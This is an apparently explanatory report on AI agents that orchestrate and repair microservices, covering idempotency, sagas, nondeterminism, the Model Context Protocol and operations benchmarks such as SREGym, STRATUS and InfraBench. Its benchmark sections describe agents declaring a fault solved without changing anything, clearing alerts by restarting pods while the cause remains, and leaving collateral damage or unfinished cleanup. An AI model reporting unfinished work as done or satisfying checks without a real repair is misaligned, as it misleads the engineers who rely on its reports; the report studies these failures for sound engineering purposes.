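# AI agents that orchestrate microservices: safety, accountability and failure containment

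## Microservices and what an agent changes

A microservice is a small program that does one job, which its owners can run and update independently and other programs can call over a network. Online shops, streaming services and government websites often consist of many microservices. Orchestration means deciding which services to call or change, in what order, and what to do when one fails. Engineers used to do this entirely by writing code in advance, but companies now give part of the work to AI agents. An agent is a language model in a loop that chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. With the right tools, it can charge a customer's card or restart a database, so its mistakes take effect in working systems, often before anyone has looked at them.

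### Why companies split software, and what it costs

The older way to build a business application is as a monolith, a single program that handles every request and keeps its data in one database. *Microservices* (Lewis and Fowler, 2014), the essay that gave the newer style its standard description, explained why companies were moving away from monoliths. Changing one small part of a monolith means rebuilding and releasing the whole program, and adding capacity for one busy function means running more copies of everything. With separate services, each team releases its own on its own schedule and adds machines only where the load is. Companies usually divide services by business function, so one team handles payments, from the screen to the stored data, and another handles stock. At Amazon, the team that builds a service also runs it and is on call for failures. An agent that calls four services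 therefore relies on the work of four such teams.

Splitting a program into microservices turns steps inside it into messages across a network. These messages are slower, and one can fail while everything around it keeps working, which engineers call partial failure. If the payment service is down while the stock service still works, the program that called the payment service has to handle the failure sensibly. Netflix built the Simian Army, a set of tools that shut down services and even whole data centres during working hours, to test whether the rest could cope with the loss.

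A missing reply is harder to deal with than an error message. Suppose a program asks the payment service to charge £40 and gets no reply. The request may have got lost on the way, the service may have crashed halfway through, or the charge may have succeeded and only the reply got lost. The caller cannot tell which happened. Sending the request again is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, but charging a card is not unless the payment service takes precautions.

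*REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, part of the guidance for engineers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the usual precaution against duplicate actions. The caller attaches a unique token to its request and reuses it when it tries again. If the service has already handled a request with that token, it returns the stored first answer and does nothing more. Without tokens, a caller can fairly easily make sure that an action happens at most once (by never repeating the request) or at least once (by resending it until a confirmation arrives), but exactly once is difficult. Each service further down the chain must also receive the token and check it in the same way, or the duplicate appears one step later. For payment services that do not accept such tokens, AWS's documentation on durable workflows recommends attempting the charge at most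 once, with retries switched off.

Microservices also make it harder to keep data consistent. AWS's *Saga choreography pattern* defines a transaction as a unit of work whose steps either all take effect or none do. In a monolith, the database handles this with almost no extra work. If the payment record fails to save, the database also cancels the stock reservation. When every service keeps its own database, none of them can cancel what another has done. Lewis and Fowler called transactions that span services "notoriously difficult to implement" and reported that microservice teams mostly do without them. The teams accept that the services' records will disagree for a while, and repair mistakes with compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. Lewis and Fowler considered this worthwhile as long as fixing the mistakes costs less than the business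 a company would lose by requiring greater consistency. Whether that holds depends on how many mistakes there are and how soon somebody notices them, and an agent can change both.

Data may also mean different things in different services. In the same essay's example, a customer may appear in the sales records but not in the support records, or both records may have a field with the same name but a subtly different meaning. A programmer finds this out once and writes code to handle it, while an agent has to interpret the data correctly on every run.

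### Orchestration and choreography

Services can work together with or without a coordinator. In orchestration, as AWS's *Saga patterns* describes it, a central program holds the list of steps, sends a message to one service, waits for the reply and uses it to decide which service to call next. In choreography, services react to each other's events. For example, the order service publishes an "OrderPlaced" event, and the stock service, which subscribes to that event, reserves the goods. The stock service may then publish its own event, which triggers the payment service. Choreography has no single point of failure, but as more services join, it becomes hard to trace which depends on which. An orchestrator keeps those dependencies in one place, but if it fails, the whole process stops.

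In 2014 Lewis and Fowler described a community that leaned towards choreography, and they warned that teams need good monitoring to catch the unplanned behaviour it produces. AWS's *Choosing your coordination approach* recommends choreography inside the boundary of one microservice and orchestration for work that crosses boundaries, especially where a failure means rolling back several services. An agent that uses a set of services as tools normally acts as the orchestrator, so its errors, like any orchestrator's, can reach every service in the process.

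### One order, handled two ways

When a customer buys a lamp for £40, the shop has to reserve it, charge the card, book a courier and send a confirmation email. A separate service handles each step.

In a fixed workflow, an engineer writes the sequence as code. The program requests one lamp from the stock service. If there is none, the order ends and the customer gets an apology. Otherwise, the program requests £40 from the payment service, with a token so that a retry cannot charge the customer twice. If the card is declined, the program releases the lamp. If the payment succeeds, it books the courier, and if no courier is available, it refunds the card and releases the lamp. Engineers call a sequence with such undo steps a saga. The program sends the email last because it cannot be unsent. Engineers write all these branches before the system takes its first order, so they can test each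 one, for example by simulating a declined card and checking that the lamp becomes available again.

Suppose an agent has the same services as tools, an instruction to fulfil the order, and a note from the customer saying "only if it can arrive by Friday". The workflow above has no branch for that condition. The agent can check with the courier service first, find that no van is free, and write to the customer without charging the card. On another run with the same note, it may reserve the lamp and charge the card before looking for a courier. Either sequence is a defensible reading of the instruction, but in the second the customer has been charged and the shop owes a refund.

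*Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, draws the same line between these designs. In a workflow, models and tools follow code paths set by a programmer, while in an agent, the model directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, with workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones whose steps nobody can predict. By that standard, an ordinary lamp order should stay in the fixed workflow. An agent makes more sense for the exceptions, such as the Friday notes and the half-arrived parcels, and Anthropic names customer support as a natural use, with refunds among the actions.

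### The same input, different actions

An agent does not remove any of the older difficulties. Red Hat's Suleiman Sadiq (2026), in *Agentic AI*, argues that a system of agents is a distributed system like any other, with the same delays, partial failures and need for idempotent calls. Red Hat sells software for running such systems, but the argument hardly depends on the product. The agent adds a new difficulty because nobody has written or tested the sequence of actions before it happens.

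Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, express the old assumption as a formula: next state = f(current state, input). The same order to the same shop with the same stock leads to the same result. A language model breaks this assumption because it normally picks each word with some randomness. Reducing the randomness does not fully solve the problem. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and small numerical differences that depend on the batch can change which word the model picks, and therefore which tool call the agent makes (a single request to a service, command line or programming interface).

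This affects rules as well as results. The fixed workflow always reserves before charging because the code runs in that order, but an agent given the same rule as an instruction may not follow it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues more generally that because the model samples every decision about what to do next, a check that must run before a write will run only with some probability. That probability is high for a three-step task, but the paper predicts that it will fall when twenty or more rules must all hold at once. It proposes putting the rules in ordinary code and leaving the model only the decisions that need judgement.

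Agents also make testing harder. A conventional test checks that a fixed input produces a fixed output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test of an agent may pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything, and the developer may be unable to tell whether a real defect or random sampling caused the failure.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat the same task. The study ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always gave the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the models. The order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87 across all tasks. On this measure, two runs score 0.5 if one reserves, charges, books and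 emails while the other charges, reserves, books and emails, because two of the four positions differ. Agreement on the arguments, the details the agent fills in for each call, was lower at 0.69, and fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests.

Yagubyan then checked which kinds of variation were associated with failure. When the sequence of tools was stable (a similarity of 0.90 or more), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Variation in the tools' arguments made no detectable difference, because most of it was in phrasing or date formats. Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began within the first two calls, and recommends monitoring those calls. The 60% figure is less informative than it seems, because even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also several generations old.

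Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. One of their two sets of tasks simulates airline customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They scored the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and in the lamp example the order determines whether the shop has to make a refund.

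The customer-service results also limit how far Yagubyan's reassurance about arguments applies. A date in another format does no harm, but the amount of a charge or refund is also an argument, and a wrong charge or refund was the violation Rabanser and colleagues found most often in those results.

Differences between results matter when they affect the next step. Mandl and colleagues propose defining in advance the properties that later steps depend on, and treating two results as equivalent if they agree on those properties. For example, two confirmation emails with different wording are equivalent for the warehouse's purposes, but two different card charges are not. Variation that doesn't affect these properties can be left until a check at the end. Where an effect cannot be reversed or compensated, the check may have to come before the action.

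There is little direct evidence that fixed control is better overall. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) had three models translate old business programs from COBOL to Python, and changed only whether a fixed program or the model itself controlled the steps. Fixed control improved accuracy in the worst runs by at most one percentage point, while model control produced a fully working translation more often, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The large difference was in cost, because fixed control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, the units of text for which providers charge. The task also differs from many microservice operations, since a team can discard a bad translation and start again but can't do the same after charging a customer's card.

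### Agents that use services and agents that run them

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) mentions supply-chain control and the handling of software releases and incidents among the present uses of agents. These belong to two different settings. In the first, the agent calls services to complete a business task, as with the lamp, but doesn't change the services. The typical harm is a wrong charge or a double booking. It usually affects one customer at a time, though an agent that handles every order can repeat its error in every order. In the second, the agent operates the services by restarting them, changing their configuration or returning them to an earlier version. This is site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping running services available. A wrong action in this setting can stop the shop from taking any orders.

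Much of that second kind of work was automatic before agents existed. In Kubernetes, widely used software for running services on a group of machines, an engineer declares the desired state, such as three running copies of the payment service. Programs called controllers repeatedly compare the actual state with the declared one and act to correct any difference, which is called reconciliation. The *Controllers* page of the official Kubernetes documentation compares them to a thermostat. If one copy crashes, a controller has another one started, and no language model is involved. An agent is used when a restart does not help and someone has to work out why. It often acts by editing the declaration, and the controllers carry out the edit whether or not it was wise. If the agent declares zero copies of the payment service, they will shut down all three.

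In both settings, a failed run leaves traces in several places. *Tracking State Footprints* distinguishes the agent's own context and files, the orchestrator's record of the plan, and external systems such as databases and web services. These differ in who can see them and who can restore them. Restarting the agent clears its own context and files but does not recall a courier who is already on the way. Engineers also cannot rely on replaying the run to find out what happened, because the replay may take a different path.

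### Safety, containment and accountability

"Safety" has a narrower meaning for agents of this kind than in most discussions of AI. Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean a limit on how much harm an agent does when it fails, and calculate it as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent can therefore be safe but not very good at its job, if its failures are harmless. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would otherwise get a respectable average.

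Failure containment means keeping a fault from spreading and repairing what it has already affected. Engineers call the services, data and users that a wrong action can affect its blast radius. An agent that can refund one order up to £50 has a small blast radius. If the same agent has unlimited access to the payment service, its blast radius includes every customer, even though the model and its error rate are unchanged.

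Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what an agent did and remedy any harm it caused. In the fixed workflow, someone wrote the faulty branch and a team owns the service it called. When an agent charges the card before checking for a courier, no engineer wrote that sequence. The shop chose to use the agent, its engineers connected the payment tool, and another company trained the model.

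## How an agent turns a goal into actions on services

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To charge a card, it writes the name of a tool and the details of the charge. An ordinary program around the model reads that text, sends the request and passes back the reply. Every action therefore goes through code that engineers control, where they can inspect, alter or refuse it. How much they can usefully check depends on how much they leave the model to decide.

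### The loop

In the lamp order with the customer's note about Friday, the goal is the instruction to fulfil the order. The surrounding program puts this goal into the model's context, the text the model receives at each step, along with the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and a record of the run so far. The model may write out a plan (courier first, then stock, then the card) or just choose the next step. It picks a tool, such as the one that lists free vans, and fills in the arguments, here a postcode and a date. The program makes the call and adds the result, a list of vans or an error message, to the context as an observation. The model then chooses again. The run ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call, or when the program stops it.

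Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, write a run as a sequence of triples:

τ = (S₁, a₁, o₁), (S₂, a₂, o₂), …, (Sₙ, aₙ, oₙ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is the observation that follows. Sₜ is the state from which the agent acts: the task, the plan, earlier actions and results, and the time, money and attempts it has left. The services can change after the agent records this state. If the agent read the stock level ten steps ago and someone else has since bought the last lamp, its next action may be wrong even if the model reasons perfectly. Babu and Agrawal list stale context, unavailable tools and malformed arguments as ways the system can fail even when the model is capable.

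### What passes through the Model Context Protocol

Each service has its own interface, and someone has to describe it to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises that description and the calls that follow. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, describes how a model calls tools through two programs, a client and a server. The client is the program around the model. The server offers the tools and carries out the calls, often by calling a service behind it. The client first asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. The client shows these to the model, the model chooses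 a tool and arguments, and the client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server. The server must validate the arguments, and it returns a result when it has done the work. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

A refund tool's schema might require an order number and a whole number of pence. It can reject an amount written in words or one above a fixed maximum, but it can't detect that a £40 refund is going to the wrong customer.

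The server receives little else. An example request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of its July version contains the protocol version, the kind of request, the tool's name and arguments, and the client software's name and version. If the server requires a login, the client also sends credentials. The client doesn't send the customer's note, the plan or the earlier steps unless the tool has an argument for them. A payment service can check that the order exists and that the caller may refund it, but a request for a mistaken refund looks the same as a request for a sensible one.

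The July version also removed sessions, so a server no longer links one call to the next by remembering the connection. If a task needs a shopping basket, the server creates one and returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into every later call. If the model copies the wrong identifier, it can add items to someone else's basket. The specification advises servers to check on each call that the caller may use the identifier, but that check won't catch the mistake if one agent handles every customer under the same login. Protocol versions with and without sessions will coexist for some time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, software built with the current official TypeScript toolkit uses the 2025 protocol unless its developers opt in to the new one.

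The server reports errors in two ways. If the tool does not exist or the request has the wrong structure, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool itself fails, for example because a departure date is in the past, the server describes the problem in an ordinary result. The client should show this result to the model so that it can correct the arguments and retry. Retrying is harmless after a rejected date but risky after a card payment that failed partway.

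### From alert to repair

Operations agents go through the same loop, with an alert in place of an order. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a test bed of 90 faults that are planted in running applications for agents to diagnose and repair. The agents get MCP servers for performance measurements, logs (the messages that programs record as they run), traces (the path of each request through the services), control of the cluster, and submitting an answer. The control tool accepts any command for kubectl, the command-line program of Kubernetes, from listing the services to deleting them, so a schema can check little more than that the argument is text.

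One of the planted faults is a wrong port number. In Kubernetes, other programs reach a service through a fixed address, which forwards each message to the port where the service listens. If the port number is wrong, every copy of the service runs normally but receives no messages. An agent can use `kubectl logs` to trace the resulting errors to the service, `kubectl describe` to compare the port numbers, and `kubectl patch` to correct the wrong one in place. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested their own system of repair agents on three faults of this kind. With GPT-4o, the system solved them in 11, 13 and 23 steps, taking less than four minutes on each.

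Chen and colleagues also printed the commands from a harder case, a hotel booking site whose databases had no disks. Someone had reinstalled the site without its storage classes, the settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes should supply. One agent read the traces and pointed to two failing operations, a location search and the recommendations on the front page. A second agent, responsible for the repair, read the front page's logs and found that the page could not connect to Consul, the directory the services use to find one another. The agent then listed the pods, the individual copies of each service, and the list showed Consul running and six databases waiting to start. The agent ignored the databases, checked Consul's ports and the network rules, found nothing wrong, and submitted the problem as solved without changing anything. An automatic check sent 117 requests to the site,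 and all failed.

The agent then read the location service's log and found that the service could not reach its database. Using two `kubectl describe` commands, it traced the problem to a missing storage class called "geo-storage". Its first command to create one contained an option that does not exist. A dry run, in which Kubernetes evaluates a command without applying it, revealed the mistake. The second command created the storage class but named an Amazon disk service as the supplier, which was wrong for this cluster. The database still had no disk, and all 117 requests failed again.

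After further attempts, a separate agent deleted the faulty storage class and the repair started again. The new attempt began with a summary of the old one that still listed Consul as the cause, so the agent restarted Consul before it looked at the disks. That diagnosis was based on a connection error from the same second the front page started up. Chen and colleagues record the fault as solved after 152 steps, 14 minutes and $6.70. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the case shows how a mistaken observation can stay in the context and influence later actions.

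Agents running newer models also mostly read during a repair. Clark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on STRATUS, compared STRATUS running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4). Between 60 and 72% of all tool calls only read the cluster through kubectl. More than four-fifths of those reads were `kubectl get`, which lists the state of components, or `kubectl logs`. On average, the agents made about 19 to 28 reads before first changing anything.

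The agents differed more in what they changed. About 40% of STRATUS's write actions were patches to settings. Claude Code and Codex most often used `kubectl rollout`, which restarts a service, and it made up 29 to 40% of their write actions. The count of write actions is somewhat high because it includes starting a temporary container to test the network and opening a connection to a service to inspect it. These made up about 30% of Codex's write actions, so its first write action was not always an attempt at repair.

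Clark and colleagues found that the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, so an agent that makes twenty reads before a change may still not have considered a second explanation. In one problem, the front page of a shop had lost a setting that it needed to send requests. STRATUS attributed the failure to a low memory limit in another service, and Claude Code attributed it to the tracing system. Neither inspected the front page in any run. In another problem, the planted fault was a wrong database password. The agent in one run mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still settled on a shortage of memory.

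### Three ways to divide the decisions

Claude Code and Codex are free-running agents, which means each uses one open-ended loop to decide what to inspect, when to stop inspecting, what to change and whether the change worked. Both had a general command line as well as kubectl, and sent 14 to 18% of their calls to general-purpose utilities. They also found the monitoring systems' addresses themselves and wrote their own requests to those systems. Engineers can decide in advance which commands such an agent may run, but they cannot know in what order it will run them, or whether it will diagnose anything before making changes.

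STRATUS has four agents, for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undoing. The order in which they work is fixed by a state machine, which is ordinary code that lists the possible stages and the permitted moves between them. In the terms of Anthropic's guide, STRATUS is a workflow whose steps contain agents. Only the mitigation and undo agents can write, and never both at once; the other two can only read. Each repair plan may contain at most 20 commands. If a repair fails, the undo agent is supposed to restore the earlier state before the next attempt.

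The model still decides what is wrong and which commands might fix it, but a filter checks each command before it runs. The filter rejects some destructive operations, such as deleting a whole namespace (a named group of services), and anything that opens an interactive session. It also rejects commands that chain several operations, because a program can check one kubectl command fairly easily but not every script that a model might write. Without the filter, 10.5% of GPT-4o's commands would have left the system hanging. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions.

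Before the first alert arrives, engineers can therefore establish that diagnosis will not change the cluster and that a repair plan will stop after 20 commands, but not that the repair will be right. In the hotel case, the dry run rejected the command with a nonexistent option but accepted the one with the wrong disk supplier, because that command was valid.

The division of labour also affects how many tokens an agent uses. STRATUS filters the monitoring data before passing it to the model. In the runs without unrelated disturbances, Claude Code used 1.81 times as many tokens as STRATUS with the same model.

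*ORACL* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoscaler, a program that gives services more capacity when traffic rises and takes it away when traffic falls. Its design leaves the model much less to decide. At regular intervals, ordinary code collects measurements and turns them into a written description. It replaces many of the numbers with words such as "low" or "high", because language models are poor at telling a processor load of 80% from one of 85%. A separate program forecasts the traffic. The model then writes its analysis in labelled sections: observations, possible problems, the expected effects of giving a service more or fewer resources, and the root cause. A parser extracts the proposed changes from the third section, a set of rules rejects the obviously unsafe ones, and an outside program applies the rest.

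The model can change only the number of copies of a service, their processor allowance and their memory. Because these are numbers, engineers can set a floor and a ceiling for each and test the system at both limits before the model runs. A proposal to run no copies of the payment service would fall below the floor, but halving the copies just before a rush might be within the limits and still slow the shop down. The design offers less certainty because Bai and colleagues describe the safety rules only in general terms and allow the parser to be a second language model, which could misread a proposal.

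This degree of control limits the range of actions, so ORACL could not have corrected the port or supplied the missing disks. Bai and colleagues report that ORACL achieved 6% better service quality over short periods than other autoscalers. They did not compare it with a free-running agent, so the result does not show which design is safer. The choice depends largely on the task. If a few numbers can express every useful action, there is little reason to give a model a command line. Unforeseen faults require a wider range of actions, so engineers have to rely more on limits around the agent and checks after it acts.

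### How an agent decides it has finished

An agent can leave a fault in place by stopping too early, or disturb a recovered system by failing to stop. In the hotel case, the agent submitted its work before it had changed anything, which shows that the model's own assessment is a poor guide to when to stop. After each attempt, STRATUS therefore uses ordinary code to check whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether components such as pods and disks are healthy. It stops only if all three checks pass.

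Alerts can clear while the cause remains. ITBench, one of the two sets of test problems Chen and colleagues used, contains 18 repair tasks. In eight of them, STRATUS could make the fault disappear by restarting the affected pods, because the program that planted the fault did not recognise the new copies. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this may not work for a real misconfiguration, which remains after a restart.

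Healthy components are even weaker evidence that customers can use the service. In another problem, someone had configured a service to start the wrong program. The program ran without crashing, so Kubernetes showed every pod as healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Because the request check failed, the agent resumed work, found the wrong program and replaced it. In the next test, all 120 requests succeeded.

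Requests can succeed even when a fault remains that users do not notice. One SREGym problem combines a wrong port with a scheduling error that keeps a monitoring service from starting. If an agent corrects only the port, users' requests succeed again, but the engineers still lack part of their monitoring. Some overloaded systems also recover briefly and then relapse, so SREGym continues to monitor them after the agent has finished.

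Requiring all three checks to pass removes many of these errors, but the checks cover only system health. If an agent charges a customer twice for a lamp, both requests can succeed without triggering an alert, while every pod stays healthy. An agent that handles orders also needs a check on the order's result, for example that there is one charge, for the right amount, against one reserved lamp.

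Some runs will never pass, so an agent also needs a limit on how long it keeps trying. STRATUS allows nine retries, and Clark and colleagues stopped every run after 30 minutes. Babu and Agrawal set separate limits on attempts, time, cost and recovery depth (how many times one repair may lead to another). When a limit is reached, their orchestrator can hand the task to a person, deliver a reduced result or give up. In their tests, which used simulated tools and planted faults, a verification step before the final answer cut undetected wrong results to zero. Results are harder to verify on live services because the agent may not be able to observe everything its actions changed.

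## How reliably agents repair running services

The strongest evidence about repair comes from live benchmarks, in which researchers deliberately break a running system, let an agent work on it and inspect the result. Companies that use such agents have also published figures, but most measure how well an agent finds the cause of a failure, not whether it restores the service.

### Success on planted faults

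Clark and colleagues released SREGym, a test bed with 90 problems, in May 2026. They ran each agent on every problem three times without unrelated disturbances and three times with them. In the disturbed runs, the test bed caused two kinds of brief fault every five minutes, such as a pod that crashed and soon recovered, or a few lost messages.

In each run, an agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against nine yes-or-no questions. The questions cover whether the agent found the right component, whether it described the fault in concrete detail (the wrong port number, for example), and whether it blamed too much or too little. A diagnosis needs seven points out of nine to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's in 95. The agent then repairs the system without learning whether its diagnosis was right. When it reports that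 it has finished, ordinary code checks whether the planted fault is gone and whether the system is healthy. A run is an end-to-end success only if both the diagnosis and the repair pass.

The table gives end-to-end success in percent, first for all 90 problems and then for the oldest and newest kinds of problem among them.

| Agent and model | All 90, quiet | All 90, disturbed | 34 older problems, quiet | 34 older, disturbed | 13 new problems, quiet | 13 new, disturbed |
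|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 60.8 | 52.0 | 28.2 | 48.7 |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 | 39.6 | 63.7 | 45.1 | 17.9 | 10.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3 | 45.9 | 57.8 | 51.0 | 15.4 | 17.9 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 10.3 | 12.8 |

Even without disturbances, the best agent failed in about two runs out of five. Disturbances mainly harmed diagnosis, lowering its success rate by ten percentage points or slightly more for every agent except the weakest. Claude Code repaired about 76% of the problems with or without disturbances. STRATUS with the same model dropped from 78.5% to 61.1% and often ran out of time.

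The 34 older problems come from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 resemble them, and the agents did about as well on those. The remaining 13 involve faults that the earlier benchmarks lack, such as failing hardware and several faults at once. On these, Claude Code's success rate fell from 60.8% to 28.2%. However, the lower figure comes from only 39 runs, and in the disturbed system Claude Code solved 48.7% of the same problems, close to its rate on the older ones. Disturbances should not make a problem easier, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference. The success rates of Codex and of STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell steeply both with and without disturbances, so the evidence that agents do worse on these new kinds of fault is stronger than the evidence for the size of Claude Code's drop.

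In one of the new problems, a machine's disk occasionally fails to read data, and the databases on that machine crash with an "input/output error". In nine quiet runs, three each by STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed heavy traffic, dropped connections or the application's error handling. None suggested testing the disk, which an engineer would normally do.

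### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Repairs succeeded in 68 to 89% of runs when the diagnosis was right and in 22 to 62% when it was wrong, depending on the agent and the conditions. In the quiet system, about a sixth to a third of each agent's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

Clark and colleagues saw two patterns behind this. In some runs, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy without finding the cause. In others, it noticed that the failure persisted and tried new explanations. In the quiet system, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. An agent that keeps trying may understand the fault by the end, but the benchmark scores only the diagnosis submitted before the repair, so the share of repairs made without understanding is lower than these figures suggest.

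SREGym checks that the planted fault is gone, so all these repairs worked at the time. Whether such a repair lasts in a real company depends on where the fault came from. Suppose the template a team uses for every release contains a wrong port number, and an agent corrects the port on the running service but reports a memory shortage. Engineers who read the report would add memory, and the next release would bring the fault back because the template is still wrong. In SREGym's overload problems, agents sometimes restored the service by correcting one setting and restarting, but no run identified both that setting and the resource limit that had made the system vulnerable.

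An agent can also name the faulty service with only a partial understanding of how the failure spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 diagnosis runs on recorded failures of a railway-ticket application. Each agent had to name the faulty service and trace the path the fault took to the service that raised the alarm. Lu and colleagues scored the links in that path from 0 to 1, deducting for missing or invented links. The best agent, which used Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90% of cases. Even in those cases, it scored only 0.67 for the links, compared with 0.82 for its list of affected services.

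### The first plausible cause

As the previous section illustrated, agents tend to settle on the first plausible anomaly they find. This does more harm in a noisy system, where the first anomaly may be a pod that crashes for a moment. In several of the disturbed runs, the agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was pursuing.

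In another SREGym run, the planted fault made every service clear out unused memory far too often. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front page and a service that finished its own work in microseconds. From this alone, it concluded that a network rule was delaying messages, but no such rule existed. The agent never checked the memory setting or performed the service restart needed to end the slowdown.

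Lu and colleagues found related errors on a different benchmark. They classified the errors in all 154 failed runs of one agent program, 50 with Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with a cheaper Qwen model. The most common error, in 86% of the Sonnet failures, was misinterpreting a measurement, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. In 54%, the agent said the fault had spread through a particular link but never tested that link. In 42%, it put too much trust in the most prominent signal, so it could blame a service with obvious symptoms instead of the less conspicuous one that caused them. They also describe agents that kept an early explanation after finding evidence against it.

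Longer investigations did not help. Failed Sonnet runs averaged 38 rounds of queries, compared with 31 for successful runs. Lu and colleagues got better results by adding a check that makes the agent tie its reasoning to evidence and then verifies the conclusion. This raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and benchmark. At least part of the problem therefore comes from how engineers organise the investigation, which they can improve without waiting for a better model.

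### A working service and an unfinished repair

SREGym checks a system soon after the repair, whereas *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at what an engineer would inherit afterwards. It tested 18 combinations of an agent program and a model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks mostly concern the infrastructure beneath microservices, such as databases, storage and job schedulers, and one involves switching a physical machine back on. In every attempt, the agent started in a fresh environment with full administrator rights and usually had 30 minutes.

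The score for an attempt is the weighted share of checks it passes. A check that a fraction *p* of all attempts passed has a weight of 1.1 − *p*, so rarely passed checks count for more. An attempt that misses only the hardest of eight checks may score about 0.53 instead of 0.875. (For two of the tasks, an attempt simply passes or fails.)

Mean scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. Claude Code with the model Fable 5 came first, but it passed every check in only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%). A company that wants to leave an agent unattended should care more about how often it passes every check than about its mean score, because somebody has to find and finish what an almost complete repair left undone.

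Gao and colleagues also sorted the checks by what they test:

- Functional checks, such as whether the service works now, passed in 91.5% of cases.
- Durability checks, such as whether the repair survives a restart, passed in 80.9%.
- Cleanup checks, which look for leftover settings, files or incident records, passed in 38.9%.

The last figure comes from only two of the 12 tasks, because the others have no cleanup checks. One, about a job scheduler, supplies 432 of the 486 results, and agents passed 44% of those. The other supplies 54, and agents passed one. The three percentages also come from different mixes of tasks, so they do not track the same repairs through successive stages. The cleanup results show a weakness on two tasks but cannot give a general rate for cleanup. The weakness affected even the best agent, Fable 5, which had six of its eight imperfect attempts on these two tasks.

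The task that only one attempt passed reproduces an incident at a university computing centre. Someone had rebuilt a data server, and its new identity did not match the central registry, so clients could not fetch data. Some agents saw a status of "approved" and stopped, leaving the outdated record in place. Others corrected the record but cut off a neighbouring server. The strongest failed attempts restored the whole service and passed 14 of 15 checks, but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Because 53 of 54 attempts missed this item, the wording of the task may be partly to blame. In a real centre, though, the marker could lead another engineer or agent to try to repair a system that already works.

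These results also show how quickly scores go out of date. Claude Code averaged 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the SREGym tests, 77.2% with Sonnet 5 and 89.2% with Fable 5. The SREGym scores above probably understate what newer agents can do, although a gain on one benchmark can't be converted into a gain on the other. Companies have begun to test their own releases on SREGym, including the agent Devin Oncall and Datadog's operations model Scout 1.0, both from October 2026.

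### Damage during diagnosis and repair

In another InfraBench task, the agent has to recover data from SQLite, a small database program. SQLite writes recent changes to a separate file, the write-ahead log, before merging them into the main database. When the agent opens the database, SQLite may remove the log, including the pages needed for the recovery. Copying the log first would prevent this loss, but in 13 of the 18 combinations the agent failed to do so at least once. This matters for designs such as STRATUS, which give the diagnosis agent read-only access, because a command that looks like a read can change the system.

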